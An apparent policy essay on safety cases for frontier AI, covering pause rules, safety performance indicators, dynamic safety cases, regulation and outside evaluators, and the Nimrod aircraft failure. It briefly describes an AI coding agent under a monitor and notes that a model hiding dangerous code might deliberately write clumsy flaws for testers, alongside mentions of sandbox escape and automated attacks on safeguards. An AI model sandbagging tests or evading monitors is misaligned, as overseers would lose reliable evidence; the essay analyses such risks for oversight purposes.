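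The operational part assigns responsibility. Another employee writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk. The training team must respond to it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the documentation, and any one of them can veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run are also held accountable for its safety in their performance reviews. The company should have a plan ready to pause every run that depends on the safety case if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security vulnerability.

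The last part covers serious misalignment incidents. Researchers should run experiments to find the cause in the model's training, while the company keeps staff informed and notifies affected outsiders as soon as possible. The company should then publish its findings and planned changes. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that developers should be able to trace where they used a misaligned model, for instance to generate training data or grade another model's answers. Otherwise they might withdraw the model but leave its influence in its successors.

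The pause rules are the most useful of these for keeping the safety case valid, because they take effect before anyone has proved that the model is dangerous. Tying safety to performance reviews is riskier, because it gives managers a reason to avoid classifying events as incidents as well as a reason to prevent them. The dissent report and the unalterable records would help only if people outside the training team examined them.

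Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that OpenAI was still developing internal policies while it investigated an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers in October, and their letter gives their side of that dispute. But on this point it supports OpenAI's decision to write down the rules for investigations in advance.

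The automatic pause matters because up to an hour could otherwise pass before anyone orders a stop. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Once a stop is ordered, a mechanism OpenAI described in November halts a research model's output within 35 seconds, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports. OpenAI has removed the delay before the order for one event by stopping work automatically when a model in training reaches the internet.

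AISI addressed the same problem for the whole industry on 12 October. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that progress has outpaced several ways of managing risk, especially now that risks emerge during development. AISI proposes to work with companies on practices that could later become formal standards, and says it is not trying to impose requirements. OpenAI's guidelines are easier to use now because they specify who can stop a run and when, but they bind only OpenAI, which can revise them. Common standards would let a reviewer compare one company's precautions with another's.

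### Tying each measurement to a claim

To check whether its safety case still holds, a developer needs measurements designed for that purpose. UL 4600, the standard for driverless vehicles and similar products, calls them safety performance indicators. Each indicator tracks a quantity that must stay within a set limit if a particular claim in the safety case is true. When the quantity crosses the limit, engineers know which claim has failed and can trace the argument upwards to find the other claims that depended on it.

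Ordinary performance figures seldom show whether a safety case is still valid. For example, a company might report that its staff review alerts in ten minutes on average. That average could stay the same while the few alerts that matter wait for hours, and the safety case might contain no claim about the average.

Take the earlier example of a company whose AI agent writes code. A monitor checks changes to access controls and other critical software before they take effect, and a person then approves them. Suppose the safety case relies on the monitor to catch at least 90% of dangerous changes. With invented numbers, an indicator for that claim could work like this:

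| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The monitor catches at least 90% of dangerous changes to critical software |
| Measurement | Each week, testers use the agent's current model to write 100 flawed changes, submit them in a test copy and count how many the monitor misses |
| Threshold | No more than 15 missed |
| Trigger | A sixteenth miss, or a week without a completed test |
| Required action | The agent immediately loses permission to change critical software; staff recheck its changes since the last successful test |
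| Return to service | A named executive restores the permission after engineers have found the cause and a new test has succeeded |

The threshold is 15 rather than 10 because the number of misses varies by chance. If the monitor catches exactly 90% of such changes, it will still miss 16 or more out of 100 in about 4% of weeks, so the company should expect around two false alarms a year. If the company replaces the model and the monitor catches only 80% of the new model's flawed changes, the chance of at least 16 misses in the first week is about 87%. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but detect the decline later.

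A missing test counts as a breach because the claim depends on current evidence. Without that rule, a busy team could keep the agent running by postponing the test.

A breached indicator means that the claim has lost its support, even if nobody has been harmed. This is the main advantage of indicators for severe risks, where waiting for accidents would be unacceptable. However, no weekly measurement can confirm that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance, so indicators have to test claims lower in the argument, and only reasoning can connect those claims to the catastrophe. The monitor's score could also mislead, because a model trying to hide dangerous code might write clumsy flaws when testers asked for them.

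AISI's incident shows what an indicator could add. If the institute had claimed that agents would contact only the outside services their task required, and had measured every contact with any other service against a limit of zero, it might have learned of the problem on 25 July instead of 28 July. But somebody would first have had to write the claim down, because an indicator can only be used to detect failures in assumptions that have been recorded.

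### Dynamic safety cases

With hundreds of claims, people would struggle to track every measurement by hand. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes software that helps developers write a safety case and revise it as the system changes. The proposal combines safety performance indicators with "checkable safety arguments", a technique from work on automated vehicles. These arguments contain formal links to the system's records, so a program can check whether the arguments still match the records. The paper demonstrates the approach on the cyber template's inability argument.

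Suppose the developer trains the model further and its score on the hacking tasks rises above the pass mark. The software can record the score, mark the claim about low scores as unsupported, and do the same to each claim that depends on it, up to the claim that the system creates no unacceptable cyber risk. It can then notify the people responsible. These steps require no judgement because the developer has already decided what the pass mark means.

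Other events require a decision that the original argument does not contain:

| Event | What software can do | What people must decide |
|---|---|---|
| A new test result arrives | Compare it with the limit and mark the affected claims | Whether the test still measures the right ability |
| The developer updates the model | List all evidence from the old version | Which of that evidence still applies |
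| Novices gain access to better free tools | Flag the old comparison group as out of date | How novices now perform, and what pass mark follows |
| Researchers discover a new kind of attack | Search the case for related claims | Whether it needs a new branch, and what would support it |
| A limit is breached | Restrict the system and alert the duty holder | Whether to repair it, accept more risk or withdraw it |

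A sensible rule would let software withdraw support for a claim but require a person to restore it, because people may rely on a dangerous system if support is restored by mistake, whereas a mistaken withdrawal only takes up some of the developer's time. The same reasoning applies to language models that draft revisions. A model could draft a new argument after a failed test, and if the company accepted such drafts automatically, its safety case would always support its latest product, even when tests failed.

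Cârlan and colleagues call their process semi-automated and stress that the original argument must be correct, especially for the most severe risks. Their demonstration uses a template with a hypothetical model, so it does not establish that the software would work on a full case under commercial pressure. The software would help keep the argument consistent with the test results, but both could still be wrong.

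### One safety case or one for each stage?

In the AISI paper *Safety Cases*, Hilton and colleagues favour separate cases for different stages of a model's life. The stages have different dangers and call for different decisions. During training, the main question may be whether the model can escape its sandbox, while after release, millions of users can try to misuse it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also divides the company's safeguards into those for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A short case for one decision is easier to write and review, and a developer can pause a training run without reopening the argument for a product already on sale. Aurora likewise has separate cases for trucks with and without a human operator.

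Feakins and colleagues, by contrast, want safety assurance to cover the whole life of the system, because later safety depends on earlier choices. If each team starts a new document, the release team may never learn that the training team had doubts about a test. Harm can also pass between stages. A misaligned model that grades another model's answers during training could affect a product released months later, perhaps without either model's release case mentioning it. AISI's tests also fell between stages, since they were part of neither the developers' training nor their public release.

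The objection to fully separate cases is convincing, but a single large document would be slow to revise and hard to approve. A developer could instead keep one hazard log and one system description for the model's whole life, and attach a separate argument and approval to each stage. When several arguments rely on the same claim, such as the monitor's ability to catch dangerous actions, they should all link to one copy. If engineers discovered a failure in the monitor after release, it would then also call into question any training run that uses the monitor.

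### When models change every few weeks

AISI published an evaluation of GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026, was testing GPT-5.6 Sol in July and reported on GPT-6 Astra in September. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case for a single model took three months. At that pace, reviewers could easily finish after the next model is released. Developers also change prompts, tools and safeguards between releases.

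Engineers handle frequent changes through change control. Before anyone alters the system, someone decides which claims the change affects and what new evidence those claims need. To save time, a developer can agree in advance on limits for a lighter review. For example, a model that gains no new tools and stays within set scores on every dangerous-capability test might need only an automated check and one person's approval. Anything outside those limits would go to a full review. The limits need their own justification, because capability tests would not show whether a new model was more inclined to misbehave.

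Small changes can also add up. Suppose a hospital allows each update of its note-summarising model to miss up to 10% more drug allergies than the version before. After seven updates the miss rate could almost double (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95), even though every update passed. The hospital should compare each version with the last one that had a full review. It must also know when the model changes, so it needs either a fixed version or a contract that requires the supplier to notify it of changes.

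Change control works only for changes that somebody notices. The world around a model can alter while the model stays the same:

- In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for getting past the safeguards of the best-defended systems. Any claim that those safeguards had withstood the best known attacks then needed new tests.
- AISI also found that agents can do more when testers let them use more computing power. A claim that a model is too weak to do harm may therefore fail when users can afford longer runs.
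- Korbak and colleagues write that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. An argument that depends on reading a model's written reasoning may have to change for its successor.

An expiry date deals with changes that nobody has noticed, because permission to use the system lapses on that date unless the duty holder reviews the case and renews it. If AISI's approval of internet access had expired every three months, someone would have had to justify it again for models far more capable than those it was written for, although they might still have made the wrong decision.

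The right length for the period depends on how fast the assumptions go out of date. AISI reports that the length of cyber tasks that agents can complete alone has been doubling every few months. If one doubling takes four months, agents could manage tasks only about a third as long when a six-month-old safety case was written. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says that OpenAI has committed, under EU rules, to consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. OpenAI must revise them sooner if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. Combining a date with specific events is sound, but six months is a long time at the current pace, and a duty to reconsider a report is weaker than an approval that expires automatically.

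Approval periods can also be too short. If the same few experts must renew dozens of approvals every month, they will start to sign them without much thought. A developer could set short periods for claims about attackers and model capabilities, and longer ones for claims about things that change slowly, such as how the company separates test data from training data.

### Models that nobody can recall

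All these methods depend on someone being able to act when a claim fails. A developer cannot withdraw copies of a model's weights after publishing them, so an expiry date on such a release would have no practical effect.

The argument for releasing weights must hold against future users with better methods and more computing power. One safeguard that stays with the weights is the removal of dangerous data before training. AISI studied this in models that work with proteins and found it effective and selective, but it did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. A developer that relied on it would have to fine-tune the model as a determined attacker might, then test it again before release. The developer would also need a margin for techniques that do not yet exist, and nobody has a good way to calculate one.

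Developers of open models have one source of evidence that frontier companies lack. AISI found in 2026 that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Before publishing the weights of a similarly capable model, an open developer can study how people used those closed models and any incidents that resulted. That record is only partly relevant, because the closed models had filters and monitoring that users could not remove. After an open release, indicators can still warn defenders and inform the decision about the next model, but the developer has to decide whether the release is safe enough before publishing the weights.

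## Who can demand, check and reject a safety case?

The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015 make it an offence to operate a new oil platform in British waters before a regulator has accepted its safety case. No law in Britain, the European Union or the United States requires a frontier AI developer to get similar permission before it trains or releases a model.

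### How Britain's regulators accept or refuse a case

The operator of a new production platform must normally submit its safety case at least six months before it starts work. For a mobile drilling rig, the deadline is at least three months before the rig enters British waters. Inspectors from HSE and the government's offshore environmental regulator assess the case together. If they find a gap, the company must respond or revise the case, and it cannot start until the regulator has accepted the case in writing. HSE charges the company for its inspectors' time.

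The company must review the whole case thoroughly at least every five years, and must have it accepted again if the installation changes materially. It must also hire independent, competent people to check the equipment that prevents or limits major accidents. The company chooses and pays these verifiers, but their approval does not bind HSE.

Nuclear operators go through more stages. ONR, the nuclear regulator, expects the operator's own independent assessors to examine an important safety case first, and a nuclear safety committee must advise on it. ONR employs more than 600 people and recovers most of its costs from the industry. Its inspectors concentrate on the parts where an error would matter most rather than rechecking every calculation. Operators also grade each modification by the harm a mistake could do, so that only the more serious ones need ONR's agreement. ONR can withhold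 permission, and a standard licence condition lets it order an operator to shut down a plant.

The Hunterston B power station in Scotland is an example of how this works when a safety case stops being true. The case for one of its reactors set a limit of 350 cracks in the graphite bricks of the core. EDF, the operator, shut the reactor down for inspection in March 2018 and found more cracks than that. It then had to write a new case for running the reactor with more cracks, including evidence that the control rods could still enter the core after a severe earthquake. ONR allowed a restart in August 2020, for about six months. The reactor had stood idle for more than two years, at EDF's expense, although nobody had been hurt.

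A new reactor design takes longer to assess. Inspectors began assessing the EPR, the reactor being built at Hinkley Point C, in 2007 and gave final acceptance in December 2012. They objected that its computer-based control and safety systems were not independent enough of one another, and the designers added a backup that does not use computers. A year before final acceptance, the inspectors issued an interim acceptance with a list of 31 unresolved issues, so the designers knew what they still had to settle. The companies behind the design paid for the assessment.

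In both cases the regulator could see the company's evidence, had specialists who could judge it, and could keep the reactor from running. Reviewers of frontier AI have had some of the evidence and some of the expertise, but not the power to refuse approval.

### What the law requires of frontier developers

The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, sets its thresholds and decides whether its safeguards are adequate. When a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the California Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from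 its internal use of models.

A company therefore has to describe how it reached its decision, but the law doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. The company may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or ignore its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company that candidly published a weak framework and followed it would comply. A company may redact trade secrets if it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the full text for five years.

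*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends this as a deliberate choice. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so California trusts them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. The evidence can inform later laws. This is a sensible way to learn when nobody knows which rules would work. But SB 53 gives officials no power to stop a model's release, even if they have verified the company's own alarming assessment of it.

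New York and Illinois have followed California's approach. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would also have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would have judged the risk first, but the state could have challenged that judgement in court. The ban was removed in negotiations with the governor.

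The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit's value depends heavily on what the auditor has to decide. Confirming that a company ran the tests it promised is ordinary audit work, but deciding whether those tests justify the remaining risk requires the judgement of a safety case reviewer, and far fewer people can do it.

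The European Union comes closest to requiring a safety case. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to set criteria for acceptable risk and to proceed only if their model meets them. They must then send the European Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report in which they justify their conclusion that the risks are acceptable, detail their safety margins, and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act.

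A company can release a model before the AI Office has accepted this report. Companies normally submit it by the time the model goes on the market, though the code allows a short delay in some circumstances. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information, evaluate the model and order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026. The Commission can therefore reject a bad argument, but probably only after people have started using the model, and a recall cannot retrieve weights already downloaded.

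| Regime | Must the company argue that the risk is acceptable? | Can anyone refuse permission? |
|---|---|---|
| British offshore regulations | Yes | Yes, before operation begins |
| California, SB 53 | No, it discloses its methods and assessments | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, as in California | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No, but independent auditors examine the company from 2028 | No |
| EU code and AI Act | Yes, against criteria that it sets itself | Not in advance, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

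Britain has some of the world's strictest safety case regimes but no equivalent law for frontier AI. AISI tests models before release only because companies agree to share them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how fragile this arrangement is. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked frontier companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days, whereas a nuclear inspector who lost access to a reactor for that long could have ordered the operator to shut it down.

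### Who decides inside the company

Where the law leaves the decision to the developer, the company's own rules matter a great deal. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. It also promises to document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what might undermine that justification. The wording closely follows the EU code, which the framework is partly meant to satisfy.

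OpenAI counts a harm as severe if, for example, a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in one incident. This is more precise than the undefined "severe harm" in Google DeepMind's scheming case, but it covers only the size of the harm. The company relies on risk tiers and "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" to assess probability. An outsider could not use the framework to show that OpenAI had accepted too much risk.

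Some of the rules put the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI treats one round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. It has also treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. The rules on outside scrutiny are much looser, since the company "may" consult independent experts but does not commit to it.

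OpenAI (2026) describes its separate Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Under the April 2025 version of that document, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. For EU purposes, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversee systemic risk. But the published governance framework names no individual who must personally accept the residual risk, whereas in the British armed forces a duty holder must do so.

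The April 2025 document also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to acknowledge the change publicly and conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. HSE would not accept an unsafe platform just because a neighbouring one was worse. However, HSE also regulates the neighbour, while no authority can hold all of OpenAI's competitors to the same standard, so the comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI.

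Google DeepMind gives the safety case a more formal role. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a critical capability level can go on general release only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. That body can block a release, but its members work for Google, and outsiders generally cannot learn what they asked or whether they have ever rejected a safety case.

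Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to hold back models that crossed certain capability thresholds until specified safeguards were in place. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the decision. In February 2026 the company dropped much of that commitment, arguing that a developer that paused alone could leave the field to less careful ones. It now relies more on publishing risk reports and plans. If a reviewer finds a serious flaw in a report, the company faces criticism and has to decide what to do, but no rule automatically stops the model.

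All three companies can also rewrite their own policies, whereas a nuclear operator cannot rewrite the conditions of its licence. At OpenAI, the legal department oversees updates to the governance framework, the relevant boards review material changes, and the company publishes those changes with its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 holds a developer to its current framework, so a company that wanted to take more risk could amend the framework first and then comply with the new version. Critics would see the change, which is a deterrent.

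### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, after signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic can require certain redactions but cannot veto them. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, on more limited terms.

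OpenAI followed in mid-November with four assessors: METR again, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. If a company releases a model every few weeks, a finding delayed by two months may concern a model it has already replaced.

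METR's first assessment under its wider access to Anthropic gives an idea of how much work an outside check takes. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for just over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Their work came to roughly 28 person-weeks, somewhat more than the four person-months that outsiders spent on DeepMind's scheming case. METR was answering only one question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, while a full safety case would raise hundreds.

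#### Who may see the evidence

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its assessment. On 27 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked the company for the full version. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day that a reason to withhold the material from the public did not justify withholding it from Parliament. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

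Byrne's distinction is a good one, and older industries already rely on it. Nuclear operators do not publish everything about their reactors' security, but they cannot withhold that information from ONR by arguing that a competitor might benefit. The public sees a shorter version of the evidence given to the regulator. Commons committees can formally call for documents, but they have little power to enforce the demand, particularly against a foreign company, and few of their members could assess the technical evidence. A specialist regulator with a duty of confidentiality would be better placed to receive it.

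#### How independent is METR?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that it is not. The newsletter appeared in September, before the company announced the detailed terms, and attacks the comparison that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had drawn with supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges makes several objections:

- METR has itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside.
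- METR has only about 35 employees, most of whom do not evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands.
- METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units in which they sell the use of their models. Some of its other funding came from a RAND programme financed by Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic.
- Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

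METR has shown some independence from the companies it evaluates. It has publicly criticised a misleading staff survey at Anthropic and disagreed with the company about whether its models might have crossed an early warning threshold. According to Bot Mutiny, METR used most of the free tokens to analyse data for the assessment, so they were more like a tool for the work than payment for it. But independence that depends on the character of current staff is not secure, and an evaluator that expects to need access again next year has a reason to hold back some criticism.

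The lack of legal authority is arguably the most serious of these objections, though Gyges considers it the least. ONR's inspectors also deal with the same companies for years, and the industry's fees pay most of their salaries, yet no operator can send them away or decide how much they may see. A bank supervisor is in a similar position. If METR kept the same staff and the same friends but had a statutory right of entry, it would be a much stronger check than a perfectly detached evaluator whom Anthropic could dismiss.

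### Proposals for a power to refuse

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants Parliament to provide that authority. Its report *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Among other things, nobody has defined which harms and risks are acceptable, companies need not provide safety evidence before release, and no authority can restrict or halt deployment. The committee praises AISI's work but stresses that it is not a regulator. If AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, voluntary cooperation does not ensure that anyone acts on the disagreement.

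For two of the other gaps, a test at release comes too late. The committee finds too few controls on training and internal use, and too few safeguards for releases that a developer cannot reverse, such as publishing a model's weights. It also proposes a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, similar to the general duties that Britain placed on employers in 1974. The committee thinks ministers accountable to Parliament must ultimately decide which risks society should accept.

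Another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had reached a similar conclusion in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report mainly about discrimination, privacy and redress. It found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to identify the risks. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reports that the committee wants an oversight body "with teeth" that covers the whole supply chain. Such a body would help with safety cases when, for example, a hospital cannot assess a model without records that only the developer holds.

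The government has moved more cautiously. In October it proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith (2026), *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles for AI: human control, transparency, independent verification and the use of AI for good. In the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he suggests that independent experts might work inside the companies. He presented the principles as the start of a conversation before Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, and did not announce a power to block a release.

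Amodei has gone further than the prime minister. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls for laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside frontier companies and let governments block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before it used a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. His plan would cover the dangers of internal use, which a safety case for public release would miss. Yet his company has refused to show Parliament the evidence on how fast its research is accelerating.

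#### Capture, cost and delay

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that leading companies favour expensive rules because smaller competitors could not afford to comply. This charge is weaker against laws that apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as California's main duties do. But a waiting period or a power to block training could favour whichever company was ahead when the rules took effect, since its rivals would need permission to catch up.

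Capture can also mean that officials come to see the industry's problems as the industry does, which is hard to avoid when so few people understand frontier AI. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its thirteen writers has joined Anthropic and another has moved to the California office that receives companies' risk summaries under SB 53. A member of its advisory group is now at OpenAI. None of these moves is improper. But a regulator that needs such people will have to hire from the companies it regulates and will lose staff to them, so it would need rules on officials' shareholdings and on how soon they may join a company whose safety case they have judged.

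Delay is a bigger problem than cost for frontier companies, which are rich enough to pay for inspectors, as oil companies do. If they had to wait five years for approval, or even six months, their models would be out of date by release. A regulator could shorten the process by grading changes, as nuclear operators do, and reserving full review for models that gain dangerous abilities or new access. The six people who reviewed DeepMind's case took three months because they worked on it about one day a week. Working full-time, they would have taken about three weeks, which is within Amodei's proposed wait. Reviewing confidential evidence and a more complete case would take longer, and the company would need time to correct any problems the reviewers found.

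#### Too few reviewers

A larger staff may be the hardest thing to obtain. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so one small organisation supplies much of the outside scrutiny of two leading developers. If it has a blind spot, both companies' reviews may share it. The EU code normally requires signatories to bring in independent evaluators, but excuses them if they have searched in good time and cannot find qualified ones. This exception is practical, but it means scrutiny can lapse where expertise is scarcest.

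Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help build a British assurance industry by setting requirements for firms that evaluate AI for critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which certifies testing and inspection bodies, would approve the firms that met them. AISI pays less than the private sector, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff, so the work would need new money as well as a wider mandate. The accreditors would also need an agreed standard for judging AI safety arguments, but METR and DeepMind's reviewers, who are among the most experienced at judging them, use different standards.

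## Have safety cases made systems safer?

Nobody has shown that safety cases reduce accidents. Many engineers who use them find them valuable, but the research consists mostly of interviews, expert opinion and a few close readings of published arguments. The best-documented failure of a safety case preceded an accident that killed 14 people.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, refuelled in flight over Afghanistan. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that eleven minutes later the crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. Within a minute the fire had broken through the pressure hull. The crew turned towards Kandahar and last made radio contact five minutes after the first warning. Shortly afterwards another pilot saw the aircraft explode.

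Fuel had most likely overflowed through a relief valve during refuelling, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped into a compartment that contained a very hot air pipe. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* notes that the valve and the pipe were both working as designed. Their positions created the danger, and this flaw had been in the aircraft for decades.

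The Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the aircraft by 2005, after four years' work at a cost of £400,000. Its engineers had listed a fire involving the hot pipe as Hazard H73. But according to the official findings reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, they never assessed it properly and left it "Open" and "Unclassified". Overall, 40% of the hazards were still open and 30% were unclassified. The engineers also missed the route by which overflowing fuel could reach the pipe, although earlier flights had shown that fuel could escape from the valve and re-enter the fuselage.

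The Military Aviation Authority lists several false statements in the safety case that made a fire seem less likely or less dangerous:

| What the engineers wrote | What was true |
|---|---|
| The compartment had a fire detection and suppression system | It had neither |
| Crews used the hot pipe only when starting the engines | They used it throughout the flight, for extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the pipe's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some sections had none |
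| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006, operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight |

Aircrew could have corrected the second statement, and mechanics could have corrected the fourth. But the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the whole safety case. Nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped write it, and few people there knew it existed.

The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), he blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Those involved thought they were documenting what they already knew, so the work became a paperwork exercise. Officials accepted the result during a PowerPoint presentation. Haddon-Cave also criticised QinetiQ, the independent adviser, for its part in the failure.

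Thirty years of flying was real evidence, but the conditions had changed. The aircraft were ageing, the air force was using them more heavily, and people had become used to fuel leaks. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot-air pipe ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

He concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. This judgement is more credible than most made in hindsight, because the engineers had already listed the hazard and needed only to finish assessing it. The safety case they produced may have been worse than none because, as the Military Aviation Authority points out, anyone who believed the compartment had fire suppression had less reason to examine it further.

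Haddon-Cave (2017) calls this "paper safety" in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. He found the same faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen the equipment wrote long documents that gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked the process without asking whether the argument was sound. Witnesses had described similar faults several years earlier to the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a senior railway inspector called the use of outside consultants to write safety cases "completely ineffective".

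Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended that the armed forces write short ones themselves, with a major role for those who operate and maintain the equipment. In his *Nimrod Review* statement (December 2009), he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new independent regulator, which became the Military Aviation Authority. The nuclear regulator, ONR, now includes the Nimrod lessons in its guidance to inspectors. But the reforms did not fully solve the problem, as the Military Aviation Authority later found that safety cases were "all too often" stores of evidence with no coherent argument connecting it to the claim.

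### What researchers found in other safety cases

The Nimrod case is famous because it failed, so it cannot show how common bad safety cases are. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), looked for faulty reasoning in three industrial examples. They chose them from eight that were publicly available because people without specialist knowledge could follow them. Two of the researchers read each argument separately, then agreed on which passages were fallacious:

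| Subject of the argument | Pages reviewed | Found by reviewer A | Found by reviewer B | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe | 9 | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing European airspace as a single system | 2 | 10 | 8 | 14 |

The first total overstates the number of separate mistakes, because 15 of the 29 repeated one faulty inference. One passage claimed good evidence that the pilot training design was valid. Three of its four reasons said only that parts of the training had been specified, which does not show that the specification was any good. The third example concluded that the whole airspace was safe because each region was safe, without considering what happens when one controller hands an aircraft over to another.

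The reviewers often disagreed. In the third example, working alone, one would have missed four of the 14 fallacies and the other six. A developer that relies on a single reviewer will therefore probably miss some bad reasoning.

Three hand-picked arguments, two of them preliminary, are too few to establish how common such faults are. Greenwell and colleagues also judged only the reasoning, and a safe system can have a poor argument. They turned their findings into a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers to look for, and planned controlled trials to test whether it helped. The list would have been of limited use for the Nimrod, where the worst errors were false statements of fact, because checking the reasoning could not have revealed that the fire suppression system did not exist.

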